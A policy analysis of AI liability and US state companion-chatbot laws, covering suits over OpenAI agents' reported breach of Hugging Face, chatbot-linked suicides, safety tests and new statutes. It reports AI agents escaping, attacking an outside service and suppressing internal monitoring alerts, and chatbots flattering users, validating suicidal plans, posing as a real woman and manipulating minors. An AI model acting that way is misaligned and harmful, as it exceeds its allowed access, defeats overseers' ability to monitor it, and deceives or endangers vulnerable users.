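A court decision may take years. Local governments in California also used public nuisance law against lead paint manufacturers, and that case ended in a $305 million settlement in 2019, about 19 years after it began. At the current pace of AI development, a court could still be considering the July agents long after companies had stopped using them.

A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had already sued OpenAI on September 29. The group claims that OpenAI violated California's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It also relies on a state law, in force since January 2026, that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

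Without the autonomy law, companies could excuse anything an agent did by saying it acted on its own. But the law does not settle the case, because the computer crime law applies to someone who acts "knowingly", and OpenAI says it did not know about the attack while it was happening. The plaintiffs could answer that OpenAI had seen enough earlier escapes to know what its agents might do.

OpenAI also faces a class action over the attack. Class actions let many people combine claims too small to justify separate suits, so they partly solve Shavell's problem of companies escaping liability. But the plaintiffs still have to prove a loss, and Hugging Face found that the agents accessed only five customer datasets.

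### Have lawsuits changed OpenAI's behavior?

California's lawsuit cannot have caused OpenAI's training pause, its main report on the attack, or its move to admit outside assessors, although OpenAI may have been trying to prevent a suit. OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and published the report on August 26. California announced its investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30. OpenAI named its four embedded assessors on November 16, the day California sued, but Altman had promised outside access in September.

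Lawsuits can also make companies less open. Bonta supported his case with OpenAI's own disclosures, including its report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also cited OpenAI's research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at a competing company might conclude that it is safer not to publish such findings, or not to look for them.

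That risk is a good argument for mandatory reporting, because a candid company is at less of a disadvantage if every developer must report the same incidents. Confidential reports to a regulator, as under SB 53, also give plaintiffs less material, but they leave the public less informed.

Anthropic's share-offering prospectus warned investors of large and unpredictable legal claims, but companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus because investors can sue over an omitted risk. The warning shows that Anthropic's lawyers take liability seriously, but not that the company adopted any additional safeguards because of it.

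Selling shares may have more effect than the warning. Under US securities law, investors can sue a company that sells them shares using materially false statements, and they can also sue over misleading statements it makes later. Exaggerating its safety work could therefore be expensive for Anthropic in a way it wasn't when the company was private.

### More disclosure or more safety work?

The clearest evidence that law affects developers is that five of them published fuller safety frameworks as deadlines approached under an American and a European law that ask for such documents. But the Future of Life Institute concluded that the frameworks had "weak teeth", because some still lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker.

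xAI shows how far disclosure and safety work can diverge. It published a fuller framework, yet the institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Nothing in SB 53 requires a safety team of any particular size.

Signing the EU's Code does not appear to separate careful companies from careless ones either. Meta refused to sign but was the only company whose grade rose in the summer 2026 index, while Mistral, which signed and is based in France, came last. Mistral's result does not prove that European law has failed. The Act also applies to OpenAI and Meta in Europe, so the index does not compare a regulated company with unregulated ones. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on June 3, two months before the Commission could impose fines. And the Code lets a company give its framework to the AI Office without publishing all of it, whereas the institute can grade only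 what it can see. Mistral's rank does show that being based in the EU and signing the Code were not enough to produce good public evidence of safety work.

A law that mostly requires what companies already do should have the least effect on the most careful ones. Anthropic supported SB 53, while industry groups such as the Chamber of Progress opposed it, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Anthropic already published a framework and reports on its models, so it had little to add to comply. The law could still stop such a company from quietly dropping these practices later, but that effect can't be seen until a company is tempted to drop them.

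Disclosure can lead to real improvement, as it did among the Massachusetts water suppliers. But those suppliers had to report how their water compared with legal limits that applied to everyone, and customers could see whether their supplier had exceeded them. AI companies choose their own thresholds, run most of the tests and describe the results themselves. Uuk summarizes a 2026 open letter to EU leaders, which warned that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The letter urged the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

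### When compliance displaces useful work

More paperwork can even reduce safety work. Suppose a company has 40 people who test models and fix the problems they find. If a new law takes up the time of eight of them and the company hires nobody else, it has 20% less capacity for testing and fixing, even though outsiders see more reports.

The people who best understand an incident are often those who can prevent the next one. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI had to answer questions from California and the European Commission while it was rebuilding its test environments. It has not said whether answering them slowed the rebuilding.

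Anthropic made its full risk assessments less frequent in 2024 because they were taking time away from other work. SB 53 requires summaries of internal risks every three months by default, although a developer can propose another reasonable schedule.

For the largest developers, this objection is mainly about scarce experts, since they can afford more lawyers. It is weaker when the law requires documents that a careful company would need anyway. A team that cannot explain in writing how it contains a dangerous model may not have contained it. Regulators can also limit the burden by accepting the same document, which should be easier because New York followed California's wording. The objection is strongest against reports that nobody checks, because they take staff time without giving a careless company any reason to improve.

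## What did chatbot companies do before the law required it?

Chatbots are a better test of voluntary safety investment than frontier risks because the harms have already happened and can be dated. Several companies offered similar products to teenagers, families sued over particular deaths, and the companies announced safeguards on known dates. The first US laws on companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, took effect in New York in November 2025 and in California in January 2026. Until then, companies largely chose their own safeguards, subject only to general law.

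### The risks and the safeguards

The most serious allegation against chatbots is that they encourage self-harm, by supplying information or by treating a suicidal user's reasoning as sound. Some have taken part in sexual role-play with minors. Users can become emotionally dependent on a chatbot and withdraw from family and friends. Chatbots tend toward sycophancy, or agreeing too much with users, partly because developers train them on people's ratings and people like to hear that they are right. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it because the model had become too flattering. Altman acknowledged the problem that year, according to Mashable.

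Long conversations make these risks worse. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". A model might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, then, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its own rules.

Companies can check a user's age with a document or a selfie, or estimate it from how the person uses the product. They can run classifiers that detect a crisis and display a hotline number, remind people to stop after an hour, let parents control an account, and pay staff to review alarming conversations. Reviewers and classifiers cost money, and age and session limits reduce the time people spend with the product, which matters to a company that sells subscriptions or advertising.

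| | Character.AI | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | March 2023: Belgian press reports a man's suicide after weeks of talking to a rival app's bot | August 2024: OpenAI's own report on GPT-4o raises the risk of emotional reliance | April 2025: Wall Street Journal reports sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors |
| Death | February 2024: Sewell Setzer III, aged 14 | April 2025: Adam Raine, aged 16 | March 2025: Thongbue Wongbandue, aged 76 |
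| Lawsuit or inquiry | October 2024: *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | August 2025: *Raine v. OpenAI* | August 2025: Senate inquiry into leaked guidelines |
| First safeguards afterward | October 2024: crisis pop-ups and session notices | September 2025: parental controls | August 2025: new training and limits for teenagers |
| Stricter step | November 2025: no open-ended chat for minors | January 2026: age prediction | January 2026: pause on AI characters for teenagers |

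### Character.AI and the Garcia case

Two former Google employees, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, started Character.AI in 2021. Its users talk to bots that play celebrities, fictional characters or characters the users have invented. Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, both founders and Google in October 2024. She alleged that her son died by suicide as a result of extensive and intimate conversations with the bots (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

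Within a day of the suit, Character.AI announced pop-ups directing users to a crisis line, a notice after an hour of use, and changes to reduce sensitive content for minors. In December 2024, three days after families in Texas sued, it announced a separate model for teenagers.

Character.AI argued in court that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. The judge rejected that argument at an early stage and let most of Garcia's claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). No jury decided whether the chatbot caused the death, because the company agreed in January 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's. It had already taken its strongest step on October 29, 2025, when it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by late November but could still create stories and videos. It called its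 measures "more conservative than our peers", as quoted by Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) blames "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds," but the company's accounts suggest it would have lost money even without lawsuits or safeguards. According to its chief executive's court declaration, as reported by the news site 404 Media and cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), Character.AI spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its monthly revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million.

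Character.ai plans to sell its platform to Smirks and Pangs Acquisition for more than $32 million and license some of its intellectual property to Disney for $20 million. A court hearing on both deals was due on December 7 and 8, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The new owner says it will maintain high safety standards, but the announcement does not name the safeguards that will remain.

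### OpenAI and the Raine case

Adam Raine, a California high school student, began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and later confided in it about his distress. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman on August 26, alleging that ChatGPT had isolated their son, discussed suicide methods with him and validated his plans. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that they asked for age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about suicide or self-harm methods.

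The family's *First Amended Complaint* (Edelson PC, October 2025) also alleges that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market. It alleges that Altman learned Google would present a new model on May 14, 2024, moved GPT-4o's launch to May 13, and overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. It cites press reports that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats the allegation, though that does not corroborate it. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Washington Post in 2024 that the launch had been stressful for the company's teams but that the company had not cut corners.

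Even if the allegation is true, a longer test might not have helped Raine. The team whose work was reportedly "squeezed" assesses catastrophic risks, and spending more weeks testing whether the model helps with weapons would reveal little about its conversations with a depressed teenager. The complaint's point about how OpenAI tested the model is more relevant. GPT-4o scored 100% on refusing requests for self-harm instructions when testers sent single prompts, but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The lower score is more realistic because people use ChatGPT in conversations, although the two sets of questions may also have differed in difficulty, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop.

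The family also accuses OpenAI of dismantling a rule that protected suicidal users. In its 2022 guidelines, OpenAI told ChatGPT to refuse certain kinds of content. In its May 2024 guidelines, it told ChatGPT to let users "feel heard and understood", to offer crisis resources, and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, told TIME that an instruction to keep talking contradicts the instruction not to enable self-harm.

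The complaint probably overstates the first change. The 2022 rule covered "content that promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm", not all discussion of suicide. A model could follow both later instructions by staying in the conversation while refusing to give information about methods. But this requires judgment on every message, whereas a flat refusal requires it only once, and OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards weaken over long chats.

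OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. It argued that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, that he had violated the terms of use by getting around its protections, and that he had been suicidal before he used ChatGPT. There appears to have been no verdict or settlement by early December 2026.

Many more suits have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight that state attorneys general filed on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. A California court is handling many of the private suits together. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), lawyers expect the court to add a suit over the suicide of 15-year-old Mathias Habib, which they allege followed three months of bleak philosophical conversations with ChatGPT.

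### Meta's guidelines and the federal inquiry

Meta's case differs because the problem was in its written rules. On August 14, 2025, Reuters published parts of an internal document of more than 200 pages on what Meta's chatbots could say. The document allowed the chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had reviewed and approved it. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, said these passages were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

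Reuters also reported that Wongbandue, a New Jersey man with cognitive impairments, died after falling while hurrying to meet a Meta chatbot that had assured him it was a real woman. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry the day after the report. Two weeks later, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or hold romantic conversations with teenagers.

In January 2026, Meta announced that it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters, days before a trial over child safety in New Mexico. Citing internal documents, the state's attorney general alleged that Mark Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to AI companions despite warnings from safety staff. Meta replied that the state had chosen the documents selectively.

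No penalty appears to have resulted from the guidelines themselves. *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to sweeping changes in how minors use Instagram and Facebook, but that settlement arose from complaints about social media.

On September 11, 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Character.AI, OpenAI, Meta and four other companies to explain how they test chatbots for harm, restrict children's use, profit from engagement and handle personal conversations. The Commission used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such studies can take years, and one on social media companies, ordered in December 2020, was not reported on until September 2024. The Commission does not appear to have published findings on chatbots by early December 2026. The inquiry may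 still have encouraged testing, because the companies had to describe their tests to the Commission.

### What independent tests found

A RAND team led by Ryan McBain published one of the more careful tests in August 2025. The researchers wrote 30 questions about suicide, had 13 clinicians rate how risky each would be to answer, and asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times. None of the chatbots directly answered the riskiest questions, while ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest ones. For questions in between, the chance of a direct answer had little to do with the clinicians' ratings. Gemini was much less likely than the others to answer at all. The researchers asked each question in isolation, so the test could not detect the failures in long conversations that OpenAI had described.

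Companion chatbots did much worse than general assistants in a study that Ryan Brewster and colleagues published in *JAMA Network Open* in October 2025. The researchers posed as teenagers and described three emergencies to 25 chatbots: suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug use. General assistants responded appropriately in 25 of 30 conversations, and companion chatbots did in 10 of 45. Each chatbot had only one conversation per emergency, so the results are weak evidence about any single product, but the gap between the two groups is too wide to be chance.

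Two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, tested Character.AI nine months after it had announced its separate model for teenagers. Adults using accounts registered to children talked to 50 of its bots for 50 hours and counted 669 harmful interactions, or about one every four and a half minutes. The groups campaign for children's online safety and decided for themselves what to count as harmful. Even if only a third of those interactions were harmful, that would be more than four an hour. The teenage model had not solved the problem, and within two months Character.AI announced its ban.

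The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, sent the same 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drugs to OpenAI's GPT-4o and its successor, GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025 with a new approach to sensitive requests. The center judged 43% of GPT-4o's answers harmful and 53% of GPT-5's. The difference of 11 answers could be due to chance, but the test showed no sign of improvement. GPT-5 also invited the user to continue in 99% of its answers, compared with 9% for GPT-4o.

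OpenAI objected that the researchers had used its interface for software developers, which lacks some of ChatGPT's protections, and had tested GPT-5 before an October update. In OpenAI's own test on difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the update raised the share of answers that met the company's standards from 77% to 91%. OpenAI wrote the standards and chose the conversations. Its result and the Center's can both be true because they cover different versions of GPT-5. Companies and researchers have since moved on to newer models, which neither test covers.

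### Did safeguards follow pressure?

All three companies introduced their strongest safeguards after lawsuits, press reports or official inquiries. Character.AI acted within a day of Garcia's suit, Meta acted 15 days after the Reuters report, and OpenAI introduced parental controls 34 days after the Raines sued. OpenAI had probably started work on the controls before the suit, because 34 days is hardly enough time to build and test them for hundreds of millions of users. If so, the suit affected when OpenAI released the controls more than whether it released them.

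A company may also not know about a death until the family sues. That excuse is weaker if, as the Raines allege, OpenAI's systems were tracking their son's decline. OpenAI would then have had the information but lacked investment in people or software to act on it. In any case, all three companies had some general warning before the suits and inquiries.

Chatbot companies adopted some safeguards before the law required them. OpenAI's rules called for crisis resources from May 2024, and it added reminders to take breaks three weeks before the Raine suit. Anthropic has limited its Claude chatbot to adults since its early days. The companies gave up little revenue by doing this, because a hotline number is cheap to provide, users can dismiss a reminder, and Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. The safeguards that reduced teenagers' use came later. Companies also kept their other voluntary commitments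 best when those cost little.

Legislation adds to the pressure on companies, and its effect is hard to separate from that of other pressures. Character.AI announced its ban on minors seven weeks after the federal inquiry began and 16 days after California enacted its chatbot law, which did not require such a ban. The company may have been trying to satisfy legislators, reassure judges, attract a buyer or protect children, and the timing fits all of these motives.

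Companies under similar pressure responded differently. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors, Meta withdrew its AI characters from teenagers but let them keep using its general assistant, and OpenAI kept teenagers on ChatGPT with more controls. The differences roughly follow what each company stood to lose. Character.AI's ban affected about 2.1 million of its 21 million US accounts, not counting those of children who had lied about their age. Meta's characters are a sideline to its social networks. Students are a large part of ChatGPT's audience, and many use it for schoolwork, which a ban would also have stopped.

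### What the safeguards cost

Companies argue that stricter safeguards make their products worse for most people. Altman wrote in October 2025 that OpenAI's caution about mental health had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many users without mental health problems, and that the company would relax its restrictions. Users also want some of the features that critics consider dangerous. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained about losing the older model's warmth that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. OpenAI did not retire the model from ChatGPT until February 2026.

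False alarms are unavoidable when a problem is rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would correctly flag 1,350 and wrongly flag 9,985, so only about 12% of its alarms would be correct. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, which would mean about nine million alarms a week. If one reviewer could check 500 a week, OpenAI would need about 18,000 reviewers, several times its workforce. A company in this position will probably show a hotline number to everyone it flags, which does little harm to someone who doesn't need it, and save human review for the most alarming cases.

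Mistaking an adult for a minor is more annoying, because the adult loses features. OpenAI lets these adults prove their age with a selfie or an identity document, but they give up some privacy to do so. The alternative is to mistake more children for adults and give them the adult version.

Character.AI's bankruptcy has shown how much safety monitoring can compromise users' privacy. The company's stored chats cover self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and its records include risk scores for users it had flagged, according to the states' objections to the sale. Its system for detecting crises thus produced a list of vulnerable people that a buyer could acquire. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a test by two consumer groups in which a bot posing as a therapist promised that "anything you share here stays just between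 you and me". Character.AI says that minors' accounts and data will not go to Smirks and Pangs. Adults' accounts and data will, presumably along with those of children who passed as adults.

Safeguards can also turn people away from help. Someone who mentions suicide and gets a refusal may call a hotline or may close the app. The Raines want ChatGPT to end conversations about methods, while OpenAI's guidelines told it to stay with a distressed user and encourage them to seek support. A company could do both by refusing to give any information about methods while continuing to talk about the person's distress. None of these tests followed real users after the conversation ended, so they don't show whether that approach saves more lives than ending the conversation.

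## What do state chatbot laws require?

State legislatures began turning some of these safeguards into legal duties in 2025, first in New York and then in California. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that twelve states had passed a law on consumer chatbots by July 2026. The early laws mostly require notices and a plan for responding to users who mention suicide. Some later laws also restrict how chatbots may talk to children, and California will require independent audits.

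### California's SB 243

Governor Newsom signed SB 243 on October 13, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses", can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. It exempts bots that businesses use only for purposes such as customer service, video game characters that can only discuss the game, and simple voice assistants. The duties apply to the "operator", meaning whoever makes the chatbot platform available to people in California.

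An operator must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. A service that already makes this obvious may not need to add a notice for adults. Every operator must also warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

The main safety duty concerns suicide. An operator may not let its chatbot talk to anyone unless it maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notification that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. The operator must publish details of the protocol, but the law sets no standard for how many suicidal users the protocol has to detect.

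Operators have three more duties toward users they know are minors. They must tell these users that they are interacting with AI. At least every three hours of continuing use, operators must remind them that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling a minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. Much written sexual role-play seems to fall outside this last duty. Because all three duties apply only when the operator knows a user is a minor, the law gives companies little reason to find out how old their users are.

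From July 1, 2027, each operator must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on its protocols and the number of crisis referrals it made in the previous calendar year. The reports must not include any personal information, and the office will post the data online.

SB 243 also creates a private right of action, which lets injured people sue under the statute themselves. They can recover their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees, and can ask for a court order to make the company comply. The statute's duties add to those under other laws, so a company that complies with SB 243 can still be sued for wrongful death.

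### New York's narrower definition

New York's first AI companion law, AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), took effect on November 5, 2025, and is shorter than California's. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal users and refer them to crisis services. They must also tell every user that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours. The opening notice is required no more than once a day. The law has no special duties toward minors.

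Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go into a suicide prevention fund. A violation lasting a year would cost a company at most about $5.5 million, however many users it affected. Under SB 243, by contrast, 100,000 users with one violation each could together recover $100 million, but only if each could show an injury.

New York's law also covers fewer products. A system counts as an AI companion only if its design simulates a sustained relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A general-purpose assistant may remember a user for months without asking about emotions unprompted. The law also exempts systems designed and marketed primarily for efficiency, research or technical assistance. OpenAI could use either point to argue that ChatGPT is not covered.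 That would be a serious gap, because Adam Raine first used ChatGPT for homework and only later confided in it.

California's definition depends on what a system can do, so it is more likely to cover ChatGPT. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* (2026) notes that the definition may also cover tutoring and coaching tools that their makers never intended as companions.

### The laws of 2026

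Washington and Oregon passed chatbot laws in March 2026 that take effect on January 1, 2027. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires operators to notify users at the start of every interaction, and every three hours after that, that the chatbot is not human. For minors, the notice must repeat every hour. Operators' suicide protocols must also cover eating disorders, and operators must publish how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year.

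HB 2225 goes further than SB 243 by regulating how a chatbot keeps a child's attention. An operator that knows a user is a minor, or whose product is directed at minors, must take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques". These include mimicking a romantic relationship, acting hurt when the child wants to leave, encouraging the child to keep things from their parents, and praising the child excessively to build attachment. To comply, a company has to change what the model says, so adding a pop-up is not enough.

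The Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), published before the bill passed, argued that the bill's definitions and requirements were too vague and asked for objective, testable rules. The objection is fair for "excessive praise", since people will disagree about how much encouragement a struggling student should get. It is weaker for a chatbot that pleads with a child not to log off, because a company can easily test for that.

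Washington enforces HB 2225 through its Consumer Protection Act. Mondaq's *Washington's new AI companion chatbot law* explains that injured people can sue for actual damages, which a court can triple up to a cap of $25,000. But the act allows private suits only for injury to business or property, so a family could probably recover subscription fees but would have to rely on ordinary injury law for a child's death.

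The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) uses a definition much like New York's but imposes stronger duties. Its protections for minors apply if the operator "knows or has reason to believe" that the user is under 18, so it is risky for operators to ignore signs of age, such as repeated mentions of ninth grade. The chatbot may not simulate emotional dependence on a minor or use a schedule of rewards to keep a minor talking. Injured people can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, as in California.

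Oregon's most unusual provision applies when a user remains suicidal after getting a hotline number. The operator must draw on clinical expertise to decide what "additional intervention" the chatbot then provides. OpenAI had acknowledged that safeguards weaken in long conversations, and this provision addresses that problem. But the law does not define the intervention, so an operator could choose anything from a second referral to a call from a counselor.

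Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Rhode Island also have chatbot laws, according to *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), and Hawaii had one by July. Arizona Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed a similar bill. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) finds that all the laws enacted by June require crisis referrals. Connecticut and Rhode Island also require referrals for users who threaten other people. Georgia's law covers eating disorders, and the bill also required parental controls and age checks for chatbots that may produce sexual content.

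Companies complain about having to follow a different rule in each state. For example, Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island require a reminder every three hours for all users, while California, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require it only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require reminders every hour for minors and every three hours for adults. A company could satisfy the reminder rules in all eleven states by sending everyone a notice at the start and every hour, with a suggestion to take a break. This would annoy adults but need little engineering. Differences in definitions and in tests of what a company knows about a user's age are a bigger problem, because lawyers have to work out which rules apply.

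### From AB 1064 to Adam's Law

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025). It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, violence and other specified harms. Newsom wrote that such broad restrictions might unintentionally ban minors from using these products altogether, and that young people needed to learn to use AI safely. His concern was reasonable, because almost any chatbot is foreseeably capable of giving a harmful answer, and no developer can guarantee that a large language model never will.

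Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had backed AB 1064, then sought stricter rules through a ballot measure it proposed in October 2025. OpenAI filed a rival measure in December. In January 2026 they merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which included age checks, parental controls and independent audits. The merged measure does not appear to have reached the November ballot.

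Similar ideas became law through the legislature in SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. A parallel bill, AB 2023, went to the inactive file at the end of August. Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reports that Newsom signed SB 1119, which OpenAI supported, on September 10, 2026.

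CalMatters (2026) publishes the text of SB 1119, which replaces SB 243's duties toward known minors with a much longer list. Most of it applies from July 1, 2027:

- Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, an operator must assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them.
- By default, a child can chat for no more than one hour at a time and two hours a day. Push notifications are off, and the chatbot does not use past conversations in new ones, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and 17. Only a parent can change these settings.
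- The operator must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to have emotions, simulating romantic interest, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, flattering a child excessively and several other behaviors.
- An independent auditor must check compliance by January 1, 2029, or before release for later products, and then every two years.

The requirement for "reasonable measures" avoids the problem with AB 1064, because a company can comply even if its chatbot occasionally fails. The legislature also softened SB 1119. One draft would have required operators to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of the listed harms to minors, and auditors to send their reports to the attorney general. Under the final law, the attorney general receives a summary and needs a reason to request the full report.

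SB 243's duties toward known minors may lapse six months before most of their replacements begin. New California laws normally take effect on January 1, and the text that deletes these duties gives no later date.

SB 243 doesn't require a company to find out a user's age, but Adam's Law requires an operator to either determine it or give every user most of the protections meant for children. Operators will usually rely on a signal of the user's age bracket, which AB 1043, a 2025 statute, requires the phone's operating system or app store to provide. The Record's *California enacts age verification, chatbot laws* notes that AB 1043 does not require photo ID, unlike the laws in Texas and Utah that critics say violate users' privacy. But the signal depends on the age someone entered when setting up the device, so a child who lied then, or who borrows a parent's phone, will look like an adult.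 A more reliable check would probably require every user to provide more personal information.

### New York's banned features

On October 28, 2026, Governor Hochul signed a second New York law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) states that the state attorney general, Letitia James, helped write the law. It bans 12 kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, these include suggesting that the chatbot is human, implying that it has a relationship with the user, presenting its output as a personal opinion, and using flattery.

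Operators must offer several ways to check a user's age, including one without government ID, and must delete the age data afterward. The maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation, according to LaCasse. The attorney general can also ask a court to shut down a chatbot, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

CCIA, a technology trade association, had asked Hochul to veto the bill (CCIA 2026). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A chatbot that tells a 16-year-old which of two essay drafts it prefers might be expressing a prohibited opinion. The law has a section on rulemaking, so regulations may settle some of these questions.

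Broad bans like New York's are also the most vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. Courts generally let states require businesses to make factual disclosures, such as a notice that a chatbot is not human. They are much stricter about laws that restrict speech because of its content, even when the goal is to protect children. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. A state could reply that a chatbot has no opinions to express and that the law regulates a product's design. The judge in the Garcia case accepted part of that argument at an early stage, but no higher court has settled the question.

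California's risk assessments may face a challenge too. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked an earlier California law that made online businesses report on whether their services could expose children to harmful content. SB 1119 is easier to defend because a chatbot company would assess what its own product generates, not what other people post. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a free-speech challenge to any state companion chatbot law.

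| Law | Chatbots covered | Main duties | Enforcer | Penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | Designed to simulate a relationship in three listed ways | Crisis referrals, reminders for all users | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day | November 5, 2025 |
| California SB 243 | Able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Disclosure, suicide protocol, reminders for known minors | Injured people | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation | January 1, 2026 |
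| Washington HB 2225 | Able to sustain a relationship | Suicide protocol, hourly reminders for minors, limits on manipulation | Injured people, attorney general | Actual damages, which a court can triple up to $25,000 | January 1, 2027 |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Similar to New York, 2025 | Suicide protocol with further intervention, limits on emotional manipulation | Injured people | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation | January 1, 2027 |
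| New York, 2026 | Able to give ongoing, adaptive responses | Age checks, 12 banned features for minors | Attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation | January 1, 2027 |
| California SB 1119 | Same as SB 243 | Risk assessments, time limits, parental controls, audits | Public prosecutors, harmed children | Civil liability, including for actual harm to a child | July 1, 2027, for most duties |

### A 15-year-old in crisis

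California's SB 243 requires companion chatbot companies to refer users who say they want to die to a crisis service, and to have a protocol to keep their chatbots from producing suicide or self-harm content. These requirements apply to users of all ages. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also tell them that they are talking to AI and suggest a break after three hours.

The company may choose nearly everything else. It can end the conversation or let it continue, and it does not have to alert a suicidal teenager's parents, ask an employee to read the chat or call emergency services. If the company has no protocol and he is hurt as a result, he or his family can sue. They would have to show that the violation caused the injury, which is difficult because he may have had many other troubles. A company whose classifier missed his message could also argue that it obeyed the law because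 it maintained a proper protocol.

If the same conversation happens in August 2027, Adam's Law applies too. The company must give him timely support inside the app, with a clear referral to a crisis service. If it determines that the threat is "credible and imminent", it must notify a parent whose account is linked to his, give him a quick way to connect directly to 988 (the national crisis line) or a similar service, or do both. It must tell him if it is notifying a parent, and it cannot notify one if this might put him in serious danger. The statute lets companies offer the direct connection instead of alerting parents, although Lecher reported that they would have to alert them.

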